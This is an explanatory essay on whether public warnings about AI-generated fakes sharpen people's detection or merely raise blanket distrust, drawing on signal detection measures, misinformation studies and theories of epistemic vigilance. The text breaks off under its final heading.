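# Do warnings about AI fakes sharpen judgement or spread distrust?

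## What a warning about AI fakes can change, and how it is measured

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that an AI system has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a genuine recording. Examples include a clip of a minister making an announcement they never made, or a phone call in a relative's cloned voice. Such material has become cheap to make, and public bodies, schools, news outlets and platforms now warn people about it.

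A warning about AI fakes could help people identify them. It could also make people doubt everything they see, including genuine photographs and recordings. The two outcomes are easy to confuse, because a person who has only become more suspicious will also catch more fakes.

Believing a fake and dismissing a real image can both do harm. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster with severe damage. Network Rail stopped the trains until inspectors had looked at the bridge, and 32 services ran late. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a case of a fake reaching people who must act on what they see. If the damage had been real and a controller trained in the dangers of AI had dismissed the picture, that mistake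 would have been much worse than delaying 32 trains.

### The forms that awareness takes

People become aware of AI fakes in several ways, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from each.

A general warning is a statement that AI fakes exist or are dangerous, with no advice on spotting them and no claim about any particular item. Since it gives people no way to tell fake pictures from real ones, its only direct effect should be to make them more suspicious of all pictures. It might still sharpen judgement indirectly, if people who expect fakes look longer and more carefully.

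Tips and training add know-how, and people call both "literacy", but the amount of teaching varies widely. Some people get only a written list of things to look for, such as odd hands or garbled lettering. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which a text-only checklist, without example pictures or feedback, brought no significant improvement. Kamali and colleagues' own lesson for intelligence analysts was much fuller. It gave them half an hour with an expert and used 32 slides, 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones.

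An item label marks a single image, video or text as AI-generated, false or authentic. Unlike a general warning, it gives information about that specific item, so a correct label can improve readers' judgement of the item even if they cannot spot fakes themselves.

People also gradually pick up general warnings from news stories about deepfake scams and election clips, without anybody setting out to teach them. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of models for tackling health misinformation, cites research by Hoes and colleagues in which news coverage of misinformation, like fact-checks and media literacy tips, could make people more suspicious of both true and false information. This background matters for every experiment on the subject. The "unwarned" group in a study run in 2026 has been reading about deepfakes for years, so the experiment measures the effect of one more warning.

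### How well people tell real images from AI-generated ones

Studies from late 2025 and 2026 differ on how well people can already tell AI fakes from real content, with results from barely better than chance to about 85 per cent correct.

The high figure comes from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 volunteers aged 20 to 69 each judged twenty portraits, one at a time, on their website. Half the portraits were photographs, and the rest were remakes of such photographs by the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran what seems to be nearly the same test, with twenty pictures of men and women and a choice of "Real" or "AI", and 165 people scored 54 per cent.

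The choice of pictures probably explains most of the gap. Pavão wanted hard cases, so he took the captions of real photographs, ran each several times through the image generator Midjourney v7, and kept the most realistic result. He acknowledges this selection and defends it on the grounds that people who post fakes also choose their best attempt. Even within his set of 120 images, the share of viewers who judged a picture correctly ranged from 26 to 87 per cent. An experimenter who happened to draw pictures from one end of that range would report a very different result from one who drew from the other.

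Detection also depends on the generator. A later paper that reuses the portrait data, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that people caught 88.9 per cent of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80.4 per cent of those from ChatGPT-4o. Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute the high overall score to a narrow, clean task, with one face at a time and equal numbers of real and fake. They do not think the portraits were simply easy, because 19 AI models scored between 58 and 93 per cent on the same images. They suggest that people may also be learning the tell-tale signs as synthetic media become more common, but say that their data cannot test this.

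Portraits are also relatively easy to judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people, some on everyday scenes and others on weightier subjects such as war, disasters, politics and public health. Accuracy was 65 per cent for everyday scenes and 55 per cent for the weightier subjects, and nearly all of the difference came from fakes that people took for real. Some of the pictures had been shared two to six times on platforms such as WhatsApp and X. Others had been printed, or shown on a screen or projector, and then photographed or scanned. Each treatment lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The 85 per cent figure therefore probably would not hold in a news feed, where a picture of a bombed street has usually been shared and compressed several times.

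Accuracy also varies with who is looking. In the portrait data, people in their twenties got 88.5 per cent right and people in their sixties 65.9 per cent. Nearly four in five volunteers were under 40, and weighting each decade of age equally lowers the average from 85 to about 79 per cent. Volunteers on computers scored 3.65 points higher than those on phones. Everyone also had four practice portraits with the answers revealed, which may have helped; Li and colleagues found that showing people a few example images raised accuracy by eight to ten points. The 32 US government intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested averaged only 72 per cent before their lesson, despite their profession and unlimited time per image.

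All these experiments push scores up, because people asked to sort real pictures from AI ones are already on the alert. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and that accuracy rose with viewing time. He expects people scrolling through a feed to do worse than the 54 per cent in his experiment.

People seem to do worse with other media, although the figures are harder to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. The report cites one study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time, and another in which people mistook text from GPT-4o for human writing 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute conversation. The 80 per cent figure covers only fakes, so it doesn't show whether listeners can tell clones from genuine recordings. If they also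 accept 80 per cent of genuine recordings, they are guessing, but if they accept 98 per cent, they can hear some difference and are strongly inclined to trust what they hear.

### Hits, false alarms and what they add up to

Signal detection theory can separate sharper judgement from greater distrust. It is a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty and applies to any task of sorting two kinds of thing that look alike. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* gives the example of a radar operator deciding whether a blip is a plane or static.

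Here, the signal to detect is a fake. The hit rate is the share of fake items that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the person calls fake. This analysis assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Fakes give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary within both groups, so they form two overlapping bell curves on a scale from weak to strong. The viewer has a cut-off on that scale and calls a picture fake if its impression is stronger than the cut-off.

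A warning can change this arrangement in two ways. It can teach the viewer to tell real from fake better, which moves the bell curves apart. Or it can make the viewer more suspicious, which lowers the cut-off, so that a weaker impression of fakery is enough for the viewer to answer "fake". *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* makes the same distinction about people who are fooled, who may be unable to tell true from false or may accept claims too readily.

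Two formulas pull these changes apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point below which that share of the area under a standard bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

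Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the viewer cannot tell real from fake. A viewer who leans towards neither answer gets about 69 per cent correct with a d′ of 1 and about 84 per cent with a d′ of 2. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point midway between the curves. A c of 0 means no lean, and a positive c means the viewer leans towards "real". The lower c is, the more readily the viewer says "fake".

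Suppose a reader looks at 100 fakes and 100 genuine items and, before any warning, calls 60 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine items fake. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about 0.3. These values are the baseline for comparing two possible warnings.

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ | c | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 140 |
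| After warning A | 74 | 20 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 154 |
| After warning B | 74 | 33 | 1.08 | −0.10 | 141 |

Warning A improves the reader's judgement. The reader catches fourteen more fakes without rejecting any more genuine items, and sensitivity (d′) rises to about 1.5. After warning B, the reader catches the same fourteen extra fakes but also rejects thirteen more genuine items, and sensitivity does not change. This is blanket distrust, which means lower belief in both genuine and fake items with no gain in sensitivity.

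A study that shows people only fakes would record a rise from 60 to 74 in both cases, so both warnings would appear to succeed. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports a similar problem in earlier research on games meant to protect players against misinformation. One paper had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis, and another had not reported them at all.

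The table also shows why c should be read alongside d′. After warning A, c fell too, although the reader became no harsher on genuine items. The cut-off stayed where it was, but the curve for the fakes moved, which shifted the midpoint from which c is measured. A fall in c is evidence of blanket distrust only if sensitivity (d′) has not risen and false alarms have increased.

The sign of c is easy to misread in other papers because most misinformation research treats true news as the signal. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, by Pfänder and Altay, gives the same two formulas but defines a "hit" as a true item that a person rates accurate. This definition leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so when people are described as becoming more "conservative", it means they became readier to say "fake".

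Applying the formulas to the image studies gives rather different results from ranking them by percentage correct. The values below are rough because they are calculated from each group's average rates. Those for Li and colleagues use data from before the participants saw any examples.

| Study and images | Fakes called fake | Genuine called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
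| Pavão, hand-picked fakes | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes | 64.9% | 18.4% | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Li and colleagues, war, disaster, politics and similar | 46.2% | 15.8% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues, the same subjects after online sharing | 23.3% | 20.9% | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Pavão's viewers and the people who saw shared news-style pictures of wars, disasters and similar events could barely tell fakes from genuine items. Pavão's viewers called nearly half of everything fake, while the other group accepted more than three-quarters of the pictures as real, whether they were fake or genuine.

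Li and colleagues also asked their participants which way they lean when they cannot decide. Seventy per cent of the everyday group and 89 per cent of the other group said "AI-generated", which the researchers read as a crisis of trust. Yet the answers that the same people had just given leaned towards "real", and more strongly in the group that reported more suspicion. Both can be true, because the question covered only the pictures that people felt unsure about, and many fakes may never have raised a doubt. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how distrustful they have become, since what people say about their suspicion can be a poor guide to where their cut-off sits.

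### The dispute over the difference score

Instead of calculating d′, many researchers ask people to rate each item, say from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"), and subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. They call the difference discernment. If it goes up after a warning or a lesson, the intervention has worked.

The score has the merit of requiring genuine items as well as fake ones. It also separates the two warnings in the example above. If belief is measured as the share of items the reader accepts, the gap between belief in genuine items and belief in fake ones is 40 percentage points before any warning, 54 after warning A and 41 after warning B.

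The difference score, which is the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones, can change even when people's ability to tell them apart does not. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows this with a small model. True and false headlines form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, so the ability to tell them apart is fixed and only the use of the seven-point scale varies. If people spread their answers over the whole scale, true items average about 4.50 and false items about 3.50, and the score is 0.997. If they demand more evidence before giving any high rating, the score is 1.184. If they lean neither way but answer mostly with 1s and 7s, it is 2.180, more than double the first score, although they are no better at telling true from false.

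Higham offers a comparison from his own career. When he moved from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70 per cent, to Britain, where the norm was about 62, he had to change the marks on his first batch even though his opinion of the essays was the same.

Yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. Very trusting readers might call 10 of 100 fakes and 1 of 100 genuine items fake, then 58 and 20 after a warning makes them warier. Their sensitivity is about 1.04 both times, but the difference score rises from 9 points to 38. Viewers of news-style pictures in the study by Li and colleagues started out leaning towards "real", so a warning that only made people like them more suspicious could easily be mistaken for one that improved detection.

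Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that something of this kind happened with two well-known games. In *Bad News*, players take the role of a fake-news producer and gain followers with tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories; *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. Both games are based on inoculation theory, the idea that a weakened dose of manipulation builds resistance to the real thing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from five published papers using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a measure related to d′. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. AUC depends only on the order of people's ratings, and unlike d′, it does not require the two bell curves to be equally wide. A separate index of bias runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for people readier to rate news as false.

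In one experiment from 2020, the players' AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change well within what chance could produce, while their bias index rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another, from 2021, the AUC stayed at 0.88 and the bias index went from −0.16 to 0.14. The players had become more suspicious of all news. In the largest data set, with 13,564 players, the AUC did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91, alongside a larger shift in bias. But those players rated only five items, three fakes written by the researchers and two true stories from world news, which is weak evidence for a claim about telling true from false in general. In a *Go Viral!* experiment, the players' AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89, and the control group's rose nearly as much, from 0.84 to 0.86.

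The clearest case of a misleading difference score comes from a 2022 experiment on the game *Bad News*, which Higham and colleagues re-examined. Ratings of both true and fake posts fell after the game, but ratings of the fakes fell further, so the difference score rose and the original researchers reported better discernment. However, the AUC did not change significantly (0.82 before the game and 0.83 after), while the bias index more than doubled.

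The best-known case for the difference score is *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, by Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023). It does not discuss signal detection, so it does not answer these critics directly. It criticises studies that test only false items. Guay and colleagues argue that the aim should be accurate belief, and that people who refuse to believe a true report about vaccines often hold a false belief as a result. They also argue that true news is far more common than false news, so an intervention that lowers belief in both can do more harm than good. They recommend using the difference score as the main outcome, then looking at true and false items separately to see which drove the result. They add that giving equal weight to believing a true item and rejecting a false one is a value judgement, which researchers should state in advance and may replace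 with other weights.

Looking at belief in genuine and fake items separately answers only part of the criticism. It works for warning B, where it shows that belief in genuine items dropped by 13 points. It helps less with the trusting readers, whose belief fell by 19 points for genuine items and 48 for fakes, because Guay and colleagues class any intervention that lowers belief in false items more than in true ones as helpful.

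Whether that verdict is wrong depends on the question. Those readers did give more correct answers, 138 out of 200 instead of 109, and that has some value. When answers are yes or no and the test has equal numbers of fake and genuine items, the difference score is simply the percentage correct on another scale. But the readers did not become better at telling the two apart, and their gain depends on half the items being fake, which is true of few news feeds. The difference score is harder to defend for ratings from 1 to 7, because a tendency to give extreme answers is not accuracy in any mix of items. On the narrow question of whether people have become better at telling genuine from fake, the critics have the stronger case.

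*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and short videos both improved discrimination without increasing bias. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, also co-wrote several of the original game studies, but the meta-analysis uses the method that critics had asked for. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a newer test with Indian headlines, which again found no evidence that *Bad News* improves discrimination. Both results may be right, because the meta-analysis pools games with videos, and an average gain across 33 experiments doesn't rule out a particular game failing on a particular set of headlines.

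## Epistemic vigilance and the default of belief

A warning about AI fakes may sharpen people's judgement or only make them readier to call things fake. Which it does depends partly on how people decide what to believe when nobody has warned them, and researchers disagree about that. Some think people constantly check what others tell them, mostly without noticing. Others think people believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious.

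### Why communication has to pay both sides

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gave its name to the mental capacities people use to check sources and content before accepting what others tell them. Its argument begins with a conflict of interest between listeners, who gain from messages that are true and relevant, and speakers, who gain from getting listeners to think or act in ways that suit the speaker. A false message sometimes achieves this better than a true one. Sperber (2001) had already concluded, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, that communication produces false beliefs even when it is working properly.

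If listeners had lost more through deception than they gained from true messages, natural selection would have favoured people who ignored what others said. Speakers would then have gained nothing by speaking, and communication would have died out. Since people still rely on one another's word for most of what they know, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to gain more than they lose on average. They think this ability evolved together with the ability to communicate.

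Epistemic vigilance differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still watch where the strangers are heading and take more care when somebody looks distracted or aggressive. Most of this happens without conscious effort. The opposite of vigilance is blind trust, so blanket distrust after a warning would be a failure of vigilance, not a stronger form of it.

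### Checks on the source and on the content

A reliable source has to be competent, meaning it has true information, and benevolent, meaning it is willing to share that information. Both vary with the subject and the occasion. A friend who knows about Japanese prints is worth believing on that subject, but less so when she has one to sell. Judging every source this finely takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces seen for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows how quickly people form such impressions, but doesn't show whether the impressions are accurate.

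Children start checking their sources early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

Listeners check the content of a claim by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil. Your choice depends on how much you trust Lucy and how sure you were that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

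Rejecting a surprising message from an unknown source is usually easier than revising one's own beliefs, so the theory gives some reason to expect people to be stubborn. Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's authors, later claimed that people in general err towards rejecting messages rather than towards gullibility. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) cites his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) for the worry that people resist reliable information too much.

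### Belief as the starting point

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert took nearly the opposite view in the early 1990s. He argued that to understand a claim is to believe it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes time and effort. In his best-known experiment, people read invented statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters sometimes distracted people just as that word appeared. People distracted from the word FALSE tended to remember the statement as true, as Gilbert's theory predicted.

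Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is, so learning that a statement about one was false told them nothing useful and wasn't worth the effort. They cite later experiments in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used a similar method with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that participants no longer accepted them automatically.

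In *Effective filtering*, Grodniewicz interprets the research since then as supporting a compromise. People accept much of what they understand before considering who said it, but a fast check on content stops them from believing, even briefly, claims that plainly contradict what they know, such as that soft soap is edible. The slower check on the source can then only prompt them to revise a belief they already hold.

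Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built on Gilbert's idea in his truth-default theory, which he set out in a 2014 article. Levine's summary in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* is that people believe others, without even considering that a message might be false, until something triggers suspicion. He considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time. The triggers he lists, which Grodniewicz quotes, include a visible motive to deceive, a shifty manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party. A warning about AI fakes is a trigger of the last kind.

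In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to AI and misinformation. He starts with the example of students who handed in references that an AI system had made up. He argues that without a trigger, people do not ask whether such material is accurate, which leaves them open to misinformation.

Sperber and colleagues objected to any theory of this kind, arguing that people who become critical only when circumstances call for it would already have to be on watch to notice those circumstances. Grodniewicz thinks that Levine's theory needs some low-level monitoring for the same reason, and that the two accounts are therefore compatible. Even so, Levine's theory suggests that a warning makes people ask a question they were not asking, whereas Sperber and colleagues' account suggests that it strengthens a check that was already running.

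### The objection from lie detection

People are not very good at spotting deception, though they should be fairly good at it if they evolved to guard against it. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* (2013) puts average accuracy at telling lies from honest statements at about 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50. For a listener with no bias towards either answer, that is a d′ of 0.2, about as low as for Pavão's viewers judging hand-picked AI images. Training and professional experience help little. Michaelian therefore accepts that people watch for deception but denies that this does much good. He argues that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. They are honest, he says, because lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, makes most people uncomfortable, and brings punishment when discovered.

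He also borrows an explanation from Levine for the extra four points. If a test has 100 true-or-false questions, ten so easy that everybody gets them right and 90 so hard that everybody guesses, the average score will be about 55, although nobody has any special skill. In the same way, a few liars may be obvious to everyone and the rest undetectable. This could be true of AI fakes too, since accuracy in Pavão's study varied widely from image to image. If people are catching only a minority of clumsy fakes, their accuracy will fall as generators stop producing them, even if the viewers themselves don't change.

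Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that the honesty Michaelian relies on is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. As Grodniewicz reports the argument, listeners don't need to catch most lies on the spot. They catch some, often much later, and the resulting risk to a liar's reputation is enough to keep lying rare.

Grodniewicz supports this with a pooled analysis of 429 experiments in which people privately rolled a die, or did something similar, and were paid more for reporting higher results. They could lie without risk of exposure, yet they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the models that fitted these results, people want both to be honest and to look honest. This is good evidence that people care about their reputation, but it does not show that other people's vigilance made them care. Grodniewicz concedes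 that this causal claim is hard to demonstrate.

Michaelian and Sperber both expect the risk of exposure to deter liars, and for synthetic media this agreement may matter more than their dispute. Michaelian adds that the effort of making up a lie is also a deterrent. An image generator does most of that work, and somebody who posts its output from an anonymous account has little reputation to lose. Both deterrents are therefore weaker for anonymous fakes than in ordinary conversation, whichever of the two is right about conversation.

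### Why realistic fakes get past the content check

The content check stops messages that clash with what people know. According to Grodniewicz, it is almost useless against plausible falsehoods, and a good fake is plausible in two ways. Its scene fits what the viewer already believes, and it looks like a photograph. The false picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster looked like a photograph and appeared just after an earthquake, when damage to a bridge was believable.

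Older fakes often contained visible errors, such as six-fingered hands or gibberish lettering, which viewers could catch by checking the content against what they already knew. As generators improve, these errors disappear, and viewers can only judge whether the event itself is likely. This does not separate fakes from genuine pictures very well, because a genuine photograph of a freak accident may seem less likely than a fake of something everyone expects. People who respond to a warning by checking content more strictly may therefore reject surprising genuine pictures while still accepting unsurprising fakes.

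Photographs also used to escape much of this checking. Sperber and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling. If I show you a seashell, you believe in it because you have seen it, but if I tell you about it, you have to rely on me. They add that people are generally right to trust their own eyes over their memory. A photograph has long worked almost like showing, but once anybody can produce a convincing picture of anything, it works more like telling, and the viewer has to rely on whoever supplied it.

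Ordinary vigilance is poorly suited to judging information online. Sperber and colleagues think it works best face to face and is "short-sighted" about information that spreads through a whole population. A picture that has been shared many times may have no identifiable source. Each person who shares it may trust the one before, and people rarely notice that their confidence in the original should fall as the chain grows. Societies have partly made up for this with institutions that check information on everyone's behalf, such as courts that question witnesses and journals that send papers to reviewers.

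### What a warning should do

These accounts lead to three predictions about a warning, depending on what it gives people to work with.

If the warning includes a usable cue, sensitivity (d′) should rise, as it did after warning A in the earlier example, because people would have new knowledge to check the content against. But the cue has to be valid. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Michaelian reports that, of 46 studies on the question, five found that liars avert their gaze more than honest people, six found the reverse and 35 found no relationship. People who learned an equally worthless sign for spotting AI portraits would get no better at telling them from real ones.

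A warning that only signals danger, like warning B, should lower the response criterion (c) and belief in genuine items without changing sensitivity. Work by Levine and by Sperber and colleagues gives reasons to expect this. A third-party warning triggers suspicion, and vigilant people take more care in dangerous surroundings, but neither suspicion nor care gives them any information about which pictures are fake. If suspicion also makes people look longer, any gain in sensitivity should be largest for poor fakes and close to zero for excellent ones, which have few faults to notice.

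If people who doubt pictures can check the source, they should ask less often whether a picture looks real and more often who published it. They should then believe pictures from unknown accounts less, but still believe pictures from outlets with a good record, even if they become no better at judging the images themselves. An experiment that shows pictures without a source cannot detect this change. It would record only the doubt, so a reasonable turn to trusted outlets would look like blanket distrust.

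The theories differ over how far a warning that only signals danger should shift people. Levine's first experiment on lie detection, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, made some participants highly suspicious, but they still leaned towards believing. He says he has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data. On his view, a warning should lower c but leave it above zero. Gilbert's view implies that a warning will do little for hurried or distracted people, because they will not get as far as rejecting anything. On Mercier's view, many people already reject too much, and a warning would make them reject even more.

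Laboratory tests cannot settle all of this, because the task itself puts people on the alert. In Levine's terms, even the control group has left the truth default before any warning arrives, so experiments on general warnings about deepfakes may miss the largest effect of a warning, which is to make people consider deception at all.

### How people judge true and false news

The largest body of evidence on whether people lean towards belief or doubt concerns news, not AI fakes. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which people rated the accuracy of both true and false news. The data covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries and 2,167 news items, and yielded 303 estimates. Europe supplied 54 per cent of the participants, the United States 34 per cent and Africa only 2 per cent. Pfänder and Altay used only groups that had received no intervention, so the results describe how people ordinarily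 judge news in a test.

They calculated discernment as a difference score and added a "skepticism bias", which is the error rate on true items minus the error rate on false ones. Suppose one group of readers accepts 50 per cent of true items and 20 per cent of false ones. Its error rates are 50 and 20 per cent, so its skepticism bias is 30 points. A second group accepts 80 per cent of true items and 50 per cent of false ones. Its discernment is the same, but its bias is minus 30 because it errs towards belief. Signal detection measures show the same pattern: both groups have a d′ of 0.84, while c is −0.42 for the sceptical group and 0.42 for the trusting one.

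Pfänder and Altay found that people could tell true news from false quite well. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. Their errors were slightly larger on true news than on false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so the average error was 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers were available, 59 per cent leaned towards doubt and 35 per cent towards belief.

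Because both scores come from average ratings, they are open to Higham and colleagues' criticism of difference scores. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge this and report that their main findings held when they calculated d′ and c for the studies with individual answers. The lean still seems to depend heavily on the rating scale. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 with yes-or-no answers, and close to zero with a seven-point scale.

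The choice of news matters even more. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Three papers instead used headlines that were collected automatically as outlets published them and shown to participants soon afterwards. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing. In the usual experiment, then, people tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news, but this may not hold when they read the day's headlines.

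The effect of checking a claim against existing beliefs is clearer for political news, because experimenters varied whether the news suited people's own side within the same studies. People were sceptical of news that went against their side, with a bias of 0.58. For news that suited their side, the bias was −0.20, which could be due to chance. They told true from false about equally well in both cases, so the check changed how readily they believed the news without improving their judgement. The same result would be expected if a warning makes people rely more on whether a picture seems likely.

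There was less sign that people checked sources. Participants showed neither better discernment nor a different lean in studies that displayed each item's source than in studies that did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence against the prediction that doubt will move to the source. Pfänder and Altay also note that the public's trust in different outlets closely matches fact-checkers' ratings in Europe and the United States. People seem to know which outlets are reliable, and may use that knowledge more when choosing what to read than when rating headlines in a study.

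These results limit Levine's theory more than they refute it. He can fairly reply that asking people to rate accuracy is itself a trigger, so the default was never observed in these studies. But in his own experiments, people leaned towards belief even when suspicious, and they don't do so in the usual news experiment. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the truth default may apply to conversation, where most of what people hear is true, and that news is different because many people already distrust journalists. Gilbert's claim is about the first moments of understanding, which a considered rating cannot test.

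The theory of epistemic vigilance fits the finding that people can tell true news from false. Mercier's claim about rejection gets modest support from the usual experiments and none from the three papers with automatically collected headlines. These results don't clearly favour the theory, because Sperber and colleagues say that people adjust their trust to the situation but don't say where the cut-off should sit in a given case. The theory is therefore compatible with a lean towards either belief or disbelief, which makes it hard to disprove.

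Skill with headlines is also different from skill with images. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled*, a summary of a separate meta-analysis of 31 US studies, reports that older adults were better than younger ones at telling true news from false. But people in their sixties did much worse than people in their twenties with AI-generated portraits. Knowledge of the world probably helps older readers with headlines, but it is little use in deciding whether a face belongs to a real person.

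People in the usual news experiment lean towards doubt, whereas Li and colleagues' participants, who judged pictures of wars and disasters, leaned towards "real", most strongly when the pictures had been shared online. A warning that only signals danger would make the news readers doubt even more true stories. It could reduce the picture viewers' excess trust, but they could barely tell the shared fakes from the genuine pictures, so for almost every extra fake they rejected, they would also reject a genuine picture.

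## General warnings that deepfakes exist

Most people probably see general warnings about deepfakes in the news. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) searched the five most popular US news sites in March 2021 and found about 11,700 articles about deepfakes, 62.5 per cent of which contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "worried". In a public service video with more than 8.4 million views, the comedian Jordan Peele used a deepfake of Barack Obama to warn about the technology.

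General warnings about deepfakes only alert people to danger, so they should make people more likely to call any video fake (a lower response criterion, c) without making them better at telling fake from real (sensitivity, d′). Experiments on written misinformation had already found that warnings about fake news could lower belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Ternovski and colleagues were the first to test alarming messages about deepfakes in this way.

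### The first direct test

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online survey experiments in the United States in 2020. For the first, with 1,396 participants, they hired an actor to play a politician promising a law that would make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They made a deepfake of the speech by training a face-swapping model on another recording of the actor and laying the computer-generated face over his real one.

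Half the participants watched the real clip and half watched the deepfake. In each group, some also saw a notice above the clip, headed "WARNING". The notice described computer scientists' growing concern about deepfakes and explained that people could now use a computer to make others appear to say things they never said. It contained no advice and no claim about the clip itself.

At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that the clip was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake, from −0.4 to 0.1, and by 0.73 points for the real clip. Each person saw only one clip, so d′ can't be calculated for individuals, but comparing the groups serves the same purpose. If the warning had improved sensitivity, ratings would have risen more for the deepfake than for the real clip. They rose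 less, although the difference between the two rises could be due to chance. Unwarned participants could not tell the two clips apart either.

The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney, whom all 1,925 participants knew to be a Republican. They watched a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which Romney, then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to "preserve and protect a woman's right to choose". Few Republicans take that position, so a viewer might reasonably wonder whether the clip was fake. The same warning raised agreement that the clip was a deepfake by 0.26 points. Ternovski and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to make a deepfake of Romney, so this experiment tests whether the warning makes people doubt a real video, but not whether it helps them detect a fake one.

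| Clip | Warning | Disagreed that it was a deepfake | Undecided | Agreed that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional politician, deepfake | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Fictional politician, deepfake | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Romney, genuine | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Romney, genuine | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

Among those who watched Romney, the share who called a genuine recording a deepfake rose by ten percentage points after the warning, and fewer people were undecided.

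The doubt also changed what people believed about Romney. When the survey asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, warned participants were 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer "true", even though they had just watched him say so. When participants had to name three facts about Romney in their own words, the share who described him as supporting abortion rights fell by only 3.1 points.

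### Whether the warning seemed to be about the clip

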